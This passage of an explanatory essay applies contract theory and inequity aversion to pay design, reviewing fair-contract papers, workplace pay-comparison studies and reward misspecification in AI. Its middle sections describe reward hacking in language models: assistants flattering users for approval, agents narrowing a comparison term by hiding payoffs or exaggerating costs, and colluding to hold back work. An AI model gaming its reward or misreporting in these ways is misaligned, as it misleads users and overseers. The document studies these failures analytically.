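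In this explanation, the selfish agents supply most of the effort, and the principals' fairness motivates them. The trust contract relies on the agents' fairness instead, and a 40 percent share of fair agents is too small to make a generous wage profitable. Even a fair principal can use the bonus to reward only the work they can see.

Fehr and colleagues worried that the students might have been copying real workplaces, where firms have reputations to protect, so they reran the experiment with buyers and sellers instead of employers and workers. Buyers still chose bonus contracts in 85 percent of cases. The job setting therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

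### Equal pay as a rule

Computer scientists have recently studied contracts that must be fair even though the agents are selfish. The designer imposes fairness as a rule, and because the agents are selfish, pay gaps don't affect their effort. Such a rule cannot raise the principal's maximum profit, because it only removes options. When the agents themselves care about fairness, their motivation changes, which is why fairness could lower the wage bill in the example with Ben.

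In *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) consider a team working on one project worth 1 if it succeeds. Each worker gets a share of that value. A worker will make an effort only if their share is at least the cost of the effort divided by how much it raises the chance of success.

Suppose Ada and Ben each add 0.4 to the chance of success, at a cost of 0.04 for Ada and 0.16 for Ben. Ada needs a share of 0.1 and Ben needs 0.4, so hiring both earns the principal 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. Under an equal-pay rule, both must get 0.4, and the profit falls to 0.16. The principal does better to hire only Ada, for a profit of 0.36. The rule therefore leaves Ben without a job and reduces the principal's profit by a tenth.

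If a looser rule lets the higher share be up to three times the lower, the principal can pay 0.4 and 0.133 and earn about 0.37, so it hires both workers again. For two workers, Ding and colleagues prove that if the higher share can be up to r times the lower, the best unrestricted profit is at most 1 + 1/√(r + 1) times the best profit under the rule. In the worst case, the principal keeps about 59 percent of its unrestricted profit under strict equality and 67 percent with a ratio of 3. Some organisations use such limits, including the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, which have ratios between 3 and 9.

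With more workers, strict equality can reduce profit by a larger factor, but the worst-case factor grows slowly. Ding and colleagues show that a principal with 100 workers can always keep at least a seventh of the unrestricted profit under equal pay, and at least a third if the highest pay may be ten times the lowest. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst-case ratio of unrestricted profit to equal-pay profit grows in proportion to log n/log log n, where n is the number of workers, even when each worker adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. In that case, the best contract is easy to compute with the equal-pay rule but not without it. When the workers' contributions interact, Feldman and colleagues find that the problem generally stays hard even with the rule.

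*Anonymous Contracts* (2026) considers workers who have separate tasks and a principal who sees each result. The most profitable contract in this setting pays each worker just enough to make up for their own effort. If Ben finds the work twice as hard as Ada does and both succeed equally often, he gets twice as much for the same result. An anonymous contract has to pay everyone who succeeds the same amount, though that amount may depend on how many succeed.

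*Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (2025) argues that equal payments miss the subjective side of fairness. It instead uses envy-freeness, which requires that no worker would prefer another's tasks and contract to their own. *Fair Team Contracts* (2025) applies a similar swap test to joint projects and allows unequal shares that pass it. According to *Strict Fairness at What Cost?* (2026), requiring strict envy-freeness can cause an arbitrarily large loss in revenue. The paper proposes letting the principal subsidize workers who would otherwise envy someone.

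"Envy" means something different in these papers than in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Suppose Ben earns 12 for a job that Ada would hate, and she earns 8 for one she likes. If she wouldn't swap both job and pay with him, the contract is envy-free in the papers' sense. But if she compares only pay, as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, she still loses utility from the gap of 4.

Equal contracts don't guarantee equal pay either. If Ada and Ben worked on separate projects and each had a bonus of 1.76 for success, their contracts would meet the standard in *Anonymous Contracts*, but in 32 percent of cases only one of them would get the bonus.

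## How comparison changes the harm done by a misspecified reward

In the examples so far, the company paid Ada and Ben for successful projects, and success was also what it wanted. Most rewards cover only part of what the principal wants, and agents tend to neglect the rest. Caring about other parties' payoffs can reduce or increase this neglect, depending on whose payoffs the agent cares about.

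### Distortion as an angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk, which comes from luck. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) presents a simple version of Baker's model that represents distortion as an angle.

An agent does amounts a₁ and a₂ of two tasks. Leaving out luck, the value y and the performance measure p are

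y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The vector (f₁, f₂) points towards the mix of work that creates the most value for a given effort cost, and (g₁, g₂) points towards the mix that raises the measure most. Distortion is the angle θ between them. If pay is s + b·p and effort costs ½(a₁² + a₂²), a selfish agent chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. A higher bonus rate b makes the agent work more, but the mix of work still follows (g₁, g₂).

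Suppose the company wants Ada to label many photographs (a₁) and to check them (a₂). Value is a₁ + a₂, but the company can count only labels, so pay is s + b·a₁. The arrows for value and pay are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45° apart. With b = 0.5, a selfish Ada chooses (0.5, 0), which gives a value of 0.5. She does no checking because it takes effort and earns her nothing.

A higher bonus rate helps only up to a point. The ideal choice is (1, 1), which creates a value of 2 at an effort cost of 1, for a net gain of 1. When the company measures only a₁, the best bonus rate is 1, which leads to (1, 0) and a net gain of 0.5. In this model, the best rate achieves a fraction cos²θ of the possible gain, which is half at 45° and zero at 90°.

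Gibbons warns that a measure can be closely correlated with value and yet badly distorted. For example, a division's earnings and the firm's share price both follow the business cycle, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings has no reason to invest for the long run. He also cites Sears, which paid car mechanics according to the profits from repairs. The mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992.

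In Gibbons's formula, doing more of one task doesn't make the other harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies tasks that compete for the same attention, where a bonus for the measured task takes effort away from the unmeasured one. It shows that the best contract can then be a fixed wage, even if the principal has a good measure of one task and the agent responds strongly to bonuses.

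Their argument assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Suppose an agent on a fixed wage willingly works 10 hours and divides them between two tasks as the principal asks. If the value of the work is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, five hours on each gives a value of 25. With a bonus for the first task, the agent might work 12 hours, but it would spend them all on that task, and the value would be zero. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores similarly argue that such pay could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

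### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people who design AI rewards face the same problem as people who write contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Actual contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Similarly, reward designers overlook side effects, have limited time, and don't know how to turn some goals into a signal that a program can learn from. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, it circled to collect points from targets and didn't finish the race.

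Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect misspecification and look for the best incomplete reward, which can mean weakening a part that is accurate. For example, a self-driving car's designer may need to reward speed less if the only available reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable.

Language models have the same difficulty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that high scores reflect real quality early in training, but further optimisation can raise scores while making answers worse. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid environments originally built for reinforcement learners. Its results suggest that such failures come from optimising an imperfect reward with a capable model rather than from specific training choices.

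Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this problem. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output. If quality i is worth wᵢ to the principal and has a reward of rᵢ, the agent acts as if its weight on that quality were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

where λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's aims, drives its behaviour. A quality that the evaluation misses has a weight of only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Dividing the agent's weight by the principal's gives a distortion index. Suppose λ is 0.8 and three qualities are each worth 1. The reward is 1.5 for pleasing the user, 0.5 for accuracy and nothing for avoiding long-term harm. The indexes are then 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so the agent puts too much effort into pleasing the user.

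Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort, but with a fixed budget, whether something gets too much effort also depends on the other indexes. If the reward were 10 for pleasing the user and 1.5 for accuracy, accuracy would still have an index of 1.4 but would get too little effort, because pleasing the user would have an index of 8.2.

They also predict that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if the number of tests only doubled, they would cover a much smaller share of what can go wrong. The prediction is based on the number of gaps, regardless of how much each one matters, so it is of little use for estimating the size of the harm.

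People often work well under incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why using the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path and the reward doesn't cover vases, the robot knocks the vase over. A person with the same contract walks around it, because she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel guilty.

The guilt weight β is narrower than that feeling, but it can sometimes make up for the same omission in the reward. If the vase belongs to the principal, breaking it lowers the principal's payoff, and β penalizes this when the agent compares itself with the principal and is ahead. If the vase belongs to a visitor outside the agent's reference group, β gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking it.

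### Comparing pay with a colleague

In the earlier labelling example, with a bonus rate of 0.5, Ben now does the same job. Each worker has an envy weight α of 0.6 and a guilt weight β of 0.3, and they compare only their pay.

Suppose both do the same amount of labelling. If Ada does slightly more, each extra unit earns her 0.5, but she loses 0.3 × 0.5 of that to guilt, leaving 0.35. If she does slightly less, she loses 0.5 per unit in pay and another 0.6 × 0.5 through envy, a total of 0.8. An extra unit takes a₁ in effort, so she has no reason to change as long as a₁ is between 0.35 and 0.8. Any common amount in this range is stable.

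Neither worker does any checking, because it affects nobody's pay. Comparison changes how much they label, but the direction of their work stays 45° away from what the company wants.

If the workers subtract the cost of effort before comparing, the range disappears. Ada cannot affect Ben's net pay, and a unit of her own net pay is worth 0.7 to her when she is ahead and 1.6 when she is behind. Both values are positive, so she maximises her net pay by choosing 0.5, as a selfish worker would.

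Comparison with a colleague can change how workers divide their effort between tasks if the tasks compete. Suppose labelling and checking make each other harder, which adds ½a₁a₂ to the cost of effort, and Ada takes enough pride in her work to value each unit of checking at 0.4. If she is selfish, she chooses 0.4 of labelling and 0.2 of checking. At the upper end of the stable range, where fear of falling behind is strongest, both workers choose 0.8 of labelling and no checking. At the lower end, they choose 0.2 of labelling and 0.3 of checking. Envy between colleagues can therefore eliminate unmeasured work that they would otherwise do willingly, while guilt towards each other can increase it.

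### Comparing with the principal

An agent that compares itself with the principal has a direct reason to do unmeasured work. Go back to the original cost of effort, without the pride, and suppose the fixed wage s is 0.6. Ada compares her pay minus her effort cost, x, with the company's profit, y, which is value minus her pay. While she is ahead, she values an outcome at

x − 0.3(x − y) = 0.7x + 0.3y

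A unit of checking adds 1 to profit, which is worth 0.3 to her, and the effort lowers her utility by 0.7a₂, so she checks until a₂ = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. A unit of labelling adds 0.5 to her pay and 0.5 to profit, which together are worth 0.5 to her, so she labels until a₁ = 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71. Value rises from 0.5 to 1.14, and the direction of her work is now about 14° from the ideal.

If the fixed wage is zero instead, the company is ahead of her, and labelling would put it further ahead. With α = 0.6, she labels only 0.31 and checks nothing.

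| Whom the agent compares itself with | Labelling | Checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Identical colleague, pay only | 0.35–0.80 | 0 | 0.35–0.80 |
| Identical colleague, pay minus effort cost | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Principal, agent ahead (s = 0.6) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 1.14 |
| Principal, agent behind (s = 0) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

The same weights more than double the value in one case and cut it by over a third in another. They could do more harm if Ada could hurt the company without affecting the label count, for instance by damaging its equipment. Suppose doing damage takes her as much effort as the same amount of checking. At a wage of zero, she would label about 0.45 and do about 0.11 of damage, just enough to bring the company's profit down to her net pay.

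In Wang and Huang's model, an agent gives the principal's aims a fixed weight of 1 − λ. The weight an inequity-averse agent gives them depends on who is ahead. Ada, for example, gives the company's profit a weight of 0.3 when she is ahead and −0.6 when she is behind.

A higher fixed wage can also pay for itself. At a wage of 0.6, the company earns 0.19 from Ada but would lose 0.35 on a selfish worker. At 0.39, Ada works just as much and the company earns about 0.40 from her, but it would still lose 0.14 on a selfish worker. The most it could earn from a selfish worker at this bonus rate is 0.25, by paying no fixed wage. If the company can't tell the two types apart and the guilty workers feel no envy, it earns more by paying 0.39 than by paying no fixed wage only if nearly three-quarters or more of the workers have Ada's guilt weight.

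### Voluntary bonuses for unmeasured work

Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, tested a similar problem with students in Munich. An agent chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the principal earned ten times the product of the two. A total effort of 12 earned the principal 360 tokens if the agent split it evenly but 270 if the agent split it 9 and 3. Effort cost the agent 5 tokens per unit up to a total of 10, and 10 tokens per unit after that. The principal saw both efforts but could make enforceable payments only for the first.

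The principal could offer a base wage plus either a piece rate for the first task or a voluntary bonus. Partners were anonymous and met only once. If everyone were selfish, principals would earn 40 tokens from the best piece-rate contract and nothing from a bonus contract, because no principal would pay the bonus, so no agent would work for it.

Principals offered the bonus contract in 267 of 330 cases, or 81 percent. Under the piece rate, agents put an average effort of 8.95 into the first task and 2.75 into the second, and effort on the second task fell to the minimum of 1 in the last two rounds. Under the bonus contract, average effort was nearly the same on both tasks. Total effort hardly differed, at 11.70 under the piece rate and 12.05 under the bonus. But principals earned an average of 237 tokens with the bonus and 67 with the piece rate. Agents earned more with the bonus too.

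Agents' effort varied widely around the averages. Of the 261 who accepted a bonus contract, 66 chose the minimum on both tasks and 89 chose at least 9 on both. Principals paid about 12 tokens more for each extra unit of total effort and about 25 less for each unit of difference between the two tasks, so neglecting one task was costly. Working hard was still risky, since 45 of the 175 agents whose total effort was at least 10 got no bonus.

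Fehr and Schmidt explain the results as they did for single-task bonus contracts, where selfish agents work because there is a 40 percent chance that the principal is fair and will pay a bonus. Suppose the wage is 150 and the agent chooses maximum effort on both tasks, which costs the agent 150 and earns the principal 1,000. A fair principal then pays a bonus of 425. The agent's expected bonus is 170, while maximum effort costs only 140 more than minimum effort.

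Relying on the agent's fairness is more expensive. To get maximum effort from a fair agent without a bonus, the principal would have to pay 575 in advance, and selfish agents would take the money and neglect the second task. Principals who offered a piece rate paid generous base wages, averaging about 100 tokens, but got little in return. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that getting one more unit of effort on the second task took about 62 more tokens of base wage.

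The true cost was probably higher than 62 tokens per unit. That figure comes from a statistical method that estimates the effort agents would choose if there were no minimum, but 26 of the 56 agents chose the minimum. Accounting for those agents raises the cost to roughly 115 tokens per unit, more than the 90 that a unit earns the principal when effort on the first task is 9.

The experiment is good evidence that a fair judge can protect work that a contract can't cover, but weaker evidence that fair agents do such work by themselves. Fehr and Schmidt's explanation even implies that, as with single-task contracts, the selfish agents work for the bonus and the fair ones hold back. They didn't test this, since they had no separate measure of each person's fairness.

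The second task was unmeasured only in the sense that no court could verify the agents' work on it. The principals saw exactly what the agents had done. A person who reviews all of an AI agent's work before rewarding it is in a similar position, but someone who sees only the final answer can't reward care that doesn't show in it.

### How comparison adds new errors

When agents compare rewards, a designer can easily misjudge how strongly a reward will affect their behavior. Two agents with the same bonus rate of 0.5 may do anything from 0.35 to 0.8 of the measured task. This matters most when harmful behavior also raises the measure. Suppose two AI assistants get 0.5 units of reward per unit of user approval, and that helpful work and flattery raise approval equally. Each unit of helpful work is worth 1 to the principal, while each unit of flattery does 1.5 of harm. A selfish assistant does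 0.5 of each, so its net value to the principal is −0.25. If the assistants compare rewards and have Ada's weights, the net value of each can range from about −0.18 to −0.40.

Scoring agents against each other may lead them to hold back together as well as to sabotage each other. Suppose Ada's pay is s + 0.5(a₁ − a₁′), where a₁ is the amount she labels and a₁′ is the amount Ben labels, and his pay follows the same rule. If they label the same amount, each gets s however much they label, so they are both best off if neither does anything. Selfish workers can't keep to an agreement to do nothing in a single round, because the first units of labelling take almost no effort and each one earns 0.5.

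Guilt makes the agreement easier to keep. Each unit by which Ada gets ahead adds 0.5 to her pay and takes 0.5 from Ben's, so it widens the gap by 1. With a guilt weight of β = 0.3, her net gain is only 0.2 per unit, and both workers can settle on labelling as little as 0.2. With β of at least 0.5, doing nothing is stable, which is fair between the workers but harms the company.

A developer who adds fairness towards the principal to a reward still faces the original measurement problem. Ada's guilt made her check labels because her comparison included the company's true profit. To give a program the same comparison, the developer has to supply a number for that profit, which includes the value of checking. If they could measure that value, they could reward checking directly. If the recorded profit includes only labelling, the guilty agent still labels 0.71 but checks nothing, and the value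 falls from 1.14 to 0.71.

When the reward is misspecified, the comparison term is another measure the agent can exploit. The agent can narrow the recorded gap between its payoff and others' by hiding some of its own payoff or exaggerating its costs, neither of which helps the principal. It may also narrow the gap by lowering everyone's payoff, as some reinforcement learners did when they stopped collecting apples.

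### Relying on fairness

An agent that judges for itself what would benefit the principal might avoid the measurement problem. A language model may have some idea of what careful work is worth to a user, even if no score records it. In the labelling example, an agent ahead of the principal does unmeasured work in proportion to how much it thinks that work is worth. But if it wrongly believes the user wants agreement instead of accuracy, the same concern leads it to flatter the user more.

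The weights would also have to be stable across tasks. In Abels and colleagues' choice tests, three language models valued the other party's money about as much as their own, which would lead an agent to choose (1, 1), the ideal outcome. In games, they gave it almost no weight, which would lead the agent to choose (0.5, 0). A designer who relied on tests of a model's generosity could therefore conclude that it needs no reward for checking, when without one it would do no checking.

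Fairness is a more practical safeguard in the person who gives the reward than in the agent, provided that person can see the work. An agent's own fairness also helps if the agent counts the principal among those it compares itself with and the developer has tested that fairness on the actual task. But it is too unstable to justify a strong reward for a badly distorted measure. Lowering the bonus rate is safer, because it weakens the incentive to favour the measured task and shrinks the pay gaps that agents might react to.

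A developer could test whether a model's unmeasured work depends on who is ahead by giving it a task with a scored part and an unscored part, and changing only the fixed payment it is told it will receive. In the labelling example, checking falls from 0.43 to zero when the fixed payment falls from 0.6 to zero. A model that does the unscored part only because the instructions ask for it should do the same amount at either payment. This habit of following instructions would be safer to rely on than guilt, because it wouldn't disappear when the model fell behind.

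## What unequal pay does to human employees

In the contract models, envy could save the company money because Ada worked harder to avoid falling behind Ben. In real workplaces, people who learn that they earn less than their colleagues tend to work less, miss work or look for another job. Those who earn more mostly carry on as before.

### Looking up a colleague's salary

In March 2008, the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the pay of California's public employees in a searchable online database. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about it. A few days later, they surveyed all employees at those campuses about their jobs, and they matched 6,411 responses to salary records. Nearly half of the people who got the email had used the database, compared with 19 percent of the others.

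Low-paid and high-paid employees differ in many ways besides pay, so Card and colleagues compared low-paid employees who got the email with low-paid employees who didn't. Among those who earned less than the median for their department and occupation, the email lowered a satisfaction index by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, from about 21 percent. These effects were mostly among the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and employees above the median didn't react.

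These figures understate the effect of seeing the salaries, because the email increased use of the site by only 28 percentage points. If the email affected only these extra users, it made them about 15 points more likely to plan a job search (4.3/0.28). But people who look up salaries probably care more about relative pay than people who don't, so the effect on a typical employee should be between 4.3 and 15 points.

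The email mentioned research on pay inequality, which alone might have annoyed people. To check, Card and colleagues sent some employees in Los Angeles a similar email about a list of top administrators' salaries. This email had no significant effect on low-paid employees, so the reaction seems to come from seeing colleagues' pay.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula explains only part of this. The formula counts only the size of the pay gap, but an employee's rank within the department predicted the reaction better. A positive guilt weight β would also have made better-paid employees less satisfied when they learned that they earned more. Card and colleagues interpret the lopsided reaction as support for inequality aversion, but it implies a β of about zero. β may even have been negative for faculty, who made up only about 15 percent of the sample. Those who earned more than the median for faculty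 on their whole campus became more satisfied, as people who value being ahead would.

A colleague's higher salary could also be good news, because it suggests that a raise is possible. The drop in satisfaction suggests that this prospect mattered less to employees than being paid less than their colleagues. Still, Card and colleagues acknowledge that employees might be unhappy with their current pay while expecting to earn more in future.

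It is less clear whether the unhappy employees left. Card and colleagues checked the campus directories two to three years later. In the lowest-paid quarter, the email had raised the chance of leaving by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the figure is too imprecise to be much more than weak evidence. California was in a severe recession, and news of the website had spread to people who never got the email.

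Better evidence on quitting comes from a large American retailer that Arindrajit Dube, Laura Giuliano and Jonathan Leonard studied in 2019. The retailer gave raises in steps, so two workers whose old wages were within a cent of each other could end up ten cents apart. Which side of a step a worker fell on was close to random. A wage 1 percent lower led to at least 10 percent more quits. Dube, Giuliano and Leonard separated the effect of a worker's own wage from that of co-workers' wages and found that most of the response was to co-workers' wages, which suggests that workers weren't just leaving for employers who paid better. The response came mainly from workers who earned less than their peers.

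### Peers and managers

The University of California employees cared most about the pay of people in their own department. In the Los Angeles survey, 87 percent of those who visited the site because of the email looked up colleagues in their department, while about a quarter looked up high-profile employees. Among non-academic staff, the email also had a smaller effect when Card and colleagues defined "low-paid" relative to the whole campus instead of the department.

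*How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2018) tested the difference between peers and managers directly, with 2,060 employees of a large bank in Southeast Asia. Employees guessed the average salary of their peers and of people in a particular managerial position. The researchers then told a random half of them the managers' actual average salary, and did the same for peers.

Suppose two employees both think managers earn 20 percent less than they really do. One happens to get the information and revises the guess to only 10 percent too low. Apart from chance, any later difference in how hard the two work must then come from the change in belief. The measures of work came from the bank's records of door swipes, emails and sales. The table shows the estimated effect of believing that the others earn 10 percent more.

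| Measure | Managers earn 10% more | Peers earn 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the office | +1.5% | −9.4% |
| Emails sent | +1.3% | −4.3% |
| Sales | +1.1% | −7.3% |

The effect of managers' pay on sales could easily be due to chance. The effect of peers' pay on hours is statistically significant but very imprecise. Its p-value of 0.045 implies a 95 percent interval from almost zero to about −19 percent. The contrast between peers and managers is more reliable than any single figure, because it is significant for all three measures.

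Higher peer salaries made employees less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, but higher manager salaries didn't, even though the gaps were much larger. Peers usually earned within 16 percent of the employee's own salary, while managers usually earned between two and seven times as much. Learning that managers earned more led employees to expect higher salaries for themselves in five years, but they worked harder only if the manager's position was a few promotions away. The effect on effort was close to zero for positions they couldn't hope to reach.

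Cullen and Perez-Truglia warn that well-paid managers may not motivate people who have no career ladder, such as Lyft drivers. The results still matter for the contract models in which Ada envies the company instead of Ben, because her envy raised the bonus she needed. The bank's employees showed little sign of envying people above them. But a manager isn't the company, and employees in the experiment weren't told how much profit the bank kept.

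The results also suggest a reason to disclose managers' salaries. The bank's employees underestimated them by 14 percent on average. Correcting that would raise their estimate by about 16 percent and, by the figures in the table, their hours by about 2.5 percent. Card and colleagues argue, however, that employers have a strong incentive to hide salaries, because disclosure upsets the low-paid without pleasing the high-paid. A company might therefore do best to publish what each grade earns and keep individual salaries private. Employees won't necessarily pass salary information on, since what Cullen and Perez-Truglia told one employee didn't reach even that person's closest peers.

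### Less pay for the same work

In 2014 Alain Cohn and three colleagues reported an experiment that, unlike the studies so far, changed people's pay on purpose. They hired people in pairs to do identical but separate tasks for the same hourly wage, then cut the wage of both, one or neither. When both took a cut, their performance fell. When only one did, that person's performance fell more than twice as much. The cut was the same size in each case, so the difference must come from the partner's pay. Workers who kept their full wage while their partner took a cut performed as before, which again suggests a guilt weight near zero.

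In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) ran a larger, month-long version with manufacturing workers in India. In some production units, all workers got the same flat daily wage. In others, wages depended on each worker's initial productivity. The researchers could then compare people who earned the same amount but had differently paid colleagues. Where workers could not easily observe each other's output, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. It also made co-workers worse at cooperating when cooperation would have benefited them.

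The drop in attendance is more telling than the drop in output because workers lose a day's wage by staying home. With a flat wage, they lose no pay by working slowly, so lower output could be a free way to express annoyance.

Some laboratory experiments found no such effect. Card and colleagues mention two, one by Gary Charness and Peter Kuhn and one by Björn Bartling and Ferdinand von Siemens, in which workers' effort responded strongly to their own wage but not at all to a co-worker's. Both studies lasted much less than a month, and people may not care much about a laboratory partner they will never see again.

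### Gaps that workers accept

In every unequal unit of Breza and colleagues' experiment, the better-paid workers had been more productive at the start. The pay gaps therefore always had a reason, but not all the workers could see it. Where workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* reports that unequal pay had no discernible effect on output, attendance or cohesion. So a company that pays unequally needs a good reason that its workers can check for themselves.

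If workers judge pay against output, equal pay can also seem unfair. In 2010 Johannes Abeler, Steffen Altmann, Sebastian Kube and Matthias Wibral tested this in a laboratory, with one employer and two workers in each group. Some employers had to pay both workers the same, while others could set each wage separately after seeing the work. Workers put in substantially less effort under equal wages. Those who put in more effort than their colleague but got the same pay tended to work less afterwards.

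This fits the version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula that subtracts each worker's cost of effort from their pay before comparing them, because under equal pay the one who works harder ends up with less. A bonus that depends on each worker's effort can close that gap.

A fair lottery is another possible justification for a pay gap. In *Unfair Chances and Labor Supply*, Gagnon, Bosmans and Riedl (2025) hired 891 people in the UK through an online platform in 2018 to type lines of random characters. Each worker learned what a paired worker earned per line and then typed for as long as they liked, up to 65 minutes. In some pairs, both workers earned 3 pence per line or both earned 6. In others, a lottery gave one worker 3 pence and the other 6. The lottery was either fair, with each worker having a 50 percent chance of the higher rate, or unfair, with one having a 25 percent chance and the other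 75. The table gives the average number of lines typed, leaving out workers who got the higher rate despite having only a 25 percent chance of it.

| Pair | Worker on 3p | Worker on 6p |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| Unequal rates, fair lottery | 37.4 | 43.2 |
| Unequal rates, unfair lottery | 39.2 | 43.5 |

Workers who lost a fair lottery typed 13 percent fewer lines than workers whose partner also got 3 pence. Losing an unfair lottery did not reduce output by more than that. This is surprising because people deciding whether to redistribute money in experiments are more willing to accept inequality that came from fair chances. Earning more than their partner again made no significant difference to workers' output.

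The 13 percent figure is uncertain. It is borderline significant in one of the two statistical tests after correcting for multiple comparisons, and not significant in the other even without that correction. When Gagnon and colleagues pooled several similar studies, the effect shrank from 0.20 standard deviations to 0.05, or about one and a half lines. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of unfair chances, since it would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations only half the time.

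The reason a lottery is unfair may matter more to workers than the odds. In another version of the experiment, workers learned that the lottery discriminated by gender. Low-paid workers with a high-paid partner typed 22 percent less than those whose partner got the same low wage, about twice the reduction seen with the other lotteries.

### Why envy led to less work

Suppose a worker paid 3 pence a line compares total earnings with a partner paid 6 pence a line and is behind. Typing another line earns the worker 3 pence and narrows the gap by 3 pence. With the average human envy weight of 0.467, that line is worth about 4.4 pence to the worker, so envy should make the worker type more. By the same reasoning, underpaid workers in India would turn up every day, because missing a day puts them further behind.

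Gagnon and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different formula, based on earlier work by Card's and Breza's teams. In their model, a worker dislikes each unit of work done at an unequal rate. If the penalty per line is 0.467 times the 3-pence difference in rates, another line is worth only 1.6 pence to the worker. The worker can't change the rate but can avoid the penalty by stopping. The model matches the direction of the results, and it would explain why people stay at home.

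These findings don't refute the contracts that pay envious workers less. Those contracts give Ada and Ben the same terms, and a gap appears only when one project fails. In the studies by Cohn's team, Breza and colleagues, and Gagnon and colleagues, some workers had a lower wage or piece rate than their peers and couldn't change that by working harder. Envy might still make Ada work harder if success would raise her pay to Ben's. But a company that pays her a lower bonus than Ben to exploit her envy takes a considerable risk, because she may respond to the lower rate rather than to total pay.

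### Fruit pickers who held back

Workers can also hold back when everyone is on the same terms, if one person's effort reduces another's pay. In 2005 Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul published a study of a British fruit farm that changed its pay scheme halfway through a season. At first, a picker's pay depended on how much they picked relative to the average in their field that day. Later, the farm paid a fixed rate per kilogram.

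Under the relative scheme, hourly pay was roughly

w·x/x̄

where w is a target wage, x what the picker picked and x̄ the field's average. Suppose 40 people pick equal amounts and one of them then picks 1 percent more. The average rises by 0.025 percent, so that picker's pay rises by about 0.975 percent. Each of the other 39 loses about 0.025 percent, which adds up to exactly what the fast picker gained. The group as a whole earns 40w however much it picks.

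A selfish picker in a large field therefore has almost as much reason to work hard under the relative scheme as under a piece rate. But average productivity was at least 50 percent higher after the farm switched to the piece rate. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul concluded that pickers had been holding back to avoid hurting each other's pay. They held back more when they worked beside friends, but only under the relative scheme. They still favored their own pay, since pickers who gave everyone else's pay equal weight would have had no reason to pick faster.

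The pickers more likely held back because of an unspoken agreement than out of kindness. Another of the farm's fruits grew on tall, dense plants that hid the pickers from each other, and for that fruit they were about as productive under either scheme. Such an agreement would work only when the pickers could see who broke it, whereas a picker who simply cared about the others would have held back whether or not anybody was watching. The result for this fruit also makes it less likely that the weather or the pickers' increasing experience explains the jump in productivity, which is a concern because the farm didn't choose at random when to use each scheme.

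In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a guilt weight of 0.5 or more would keep two workers from competing under a relative scheme, whether or not they could observe each other. The fruit pickers behaved similarly but showed no clear sign of guilt. Under relative scoring, whether agents can observe each other may therefore matter as much as what they care about.

### When unequal pay reduces effort

The harmful effects seem to depend on four conditions, though the evidence for each varies.

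- Workers know what others earn. Card and colleagues tested this most directly, because their email changed only what people knew. Many companies meet this condition only in part, as the wrong guesses at the Southeast Asian bank show.
- The better-paid person is a comparable peer. The bank experiment is good evidence for this, although promotion prospects may have hidden some resentment of managers.
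- Workers see no good reason for the gap. Higher output counts as a reason if they can observe it, while winning a fair lottery apparently doesn't. The Indian evidence is the strongest here, but tasks with visible output may differ from other tasks in ways that also affect morale.
- Workers can reduce their effort or leave. No experiment took this freedom away to see what would happen. Card and colleagues come closest, because their email increased plans to look for a new job only among employees whose age, time in the job and other characteristics made them likely to move. People who can't leave may be just as unhappy without showing it in anything the employer measures.

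## Whether AI agents respond to unequal pay as employees do

None of these four conditions requires feelings, so software could in principle meet them. A language model can read that a colleague earns more, and it can write a worse answer. Researchers have started to put models in this position, but so far they have mostly recorded what the models say about it rather than the quality of their work.

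### Worker C

Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarise a technical document. They told each model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team, and they varied four things independently across 3,680 sessions:

- Workload. In half the sessions, the manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work over five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
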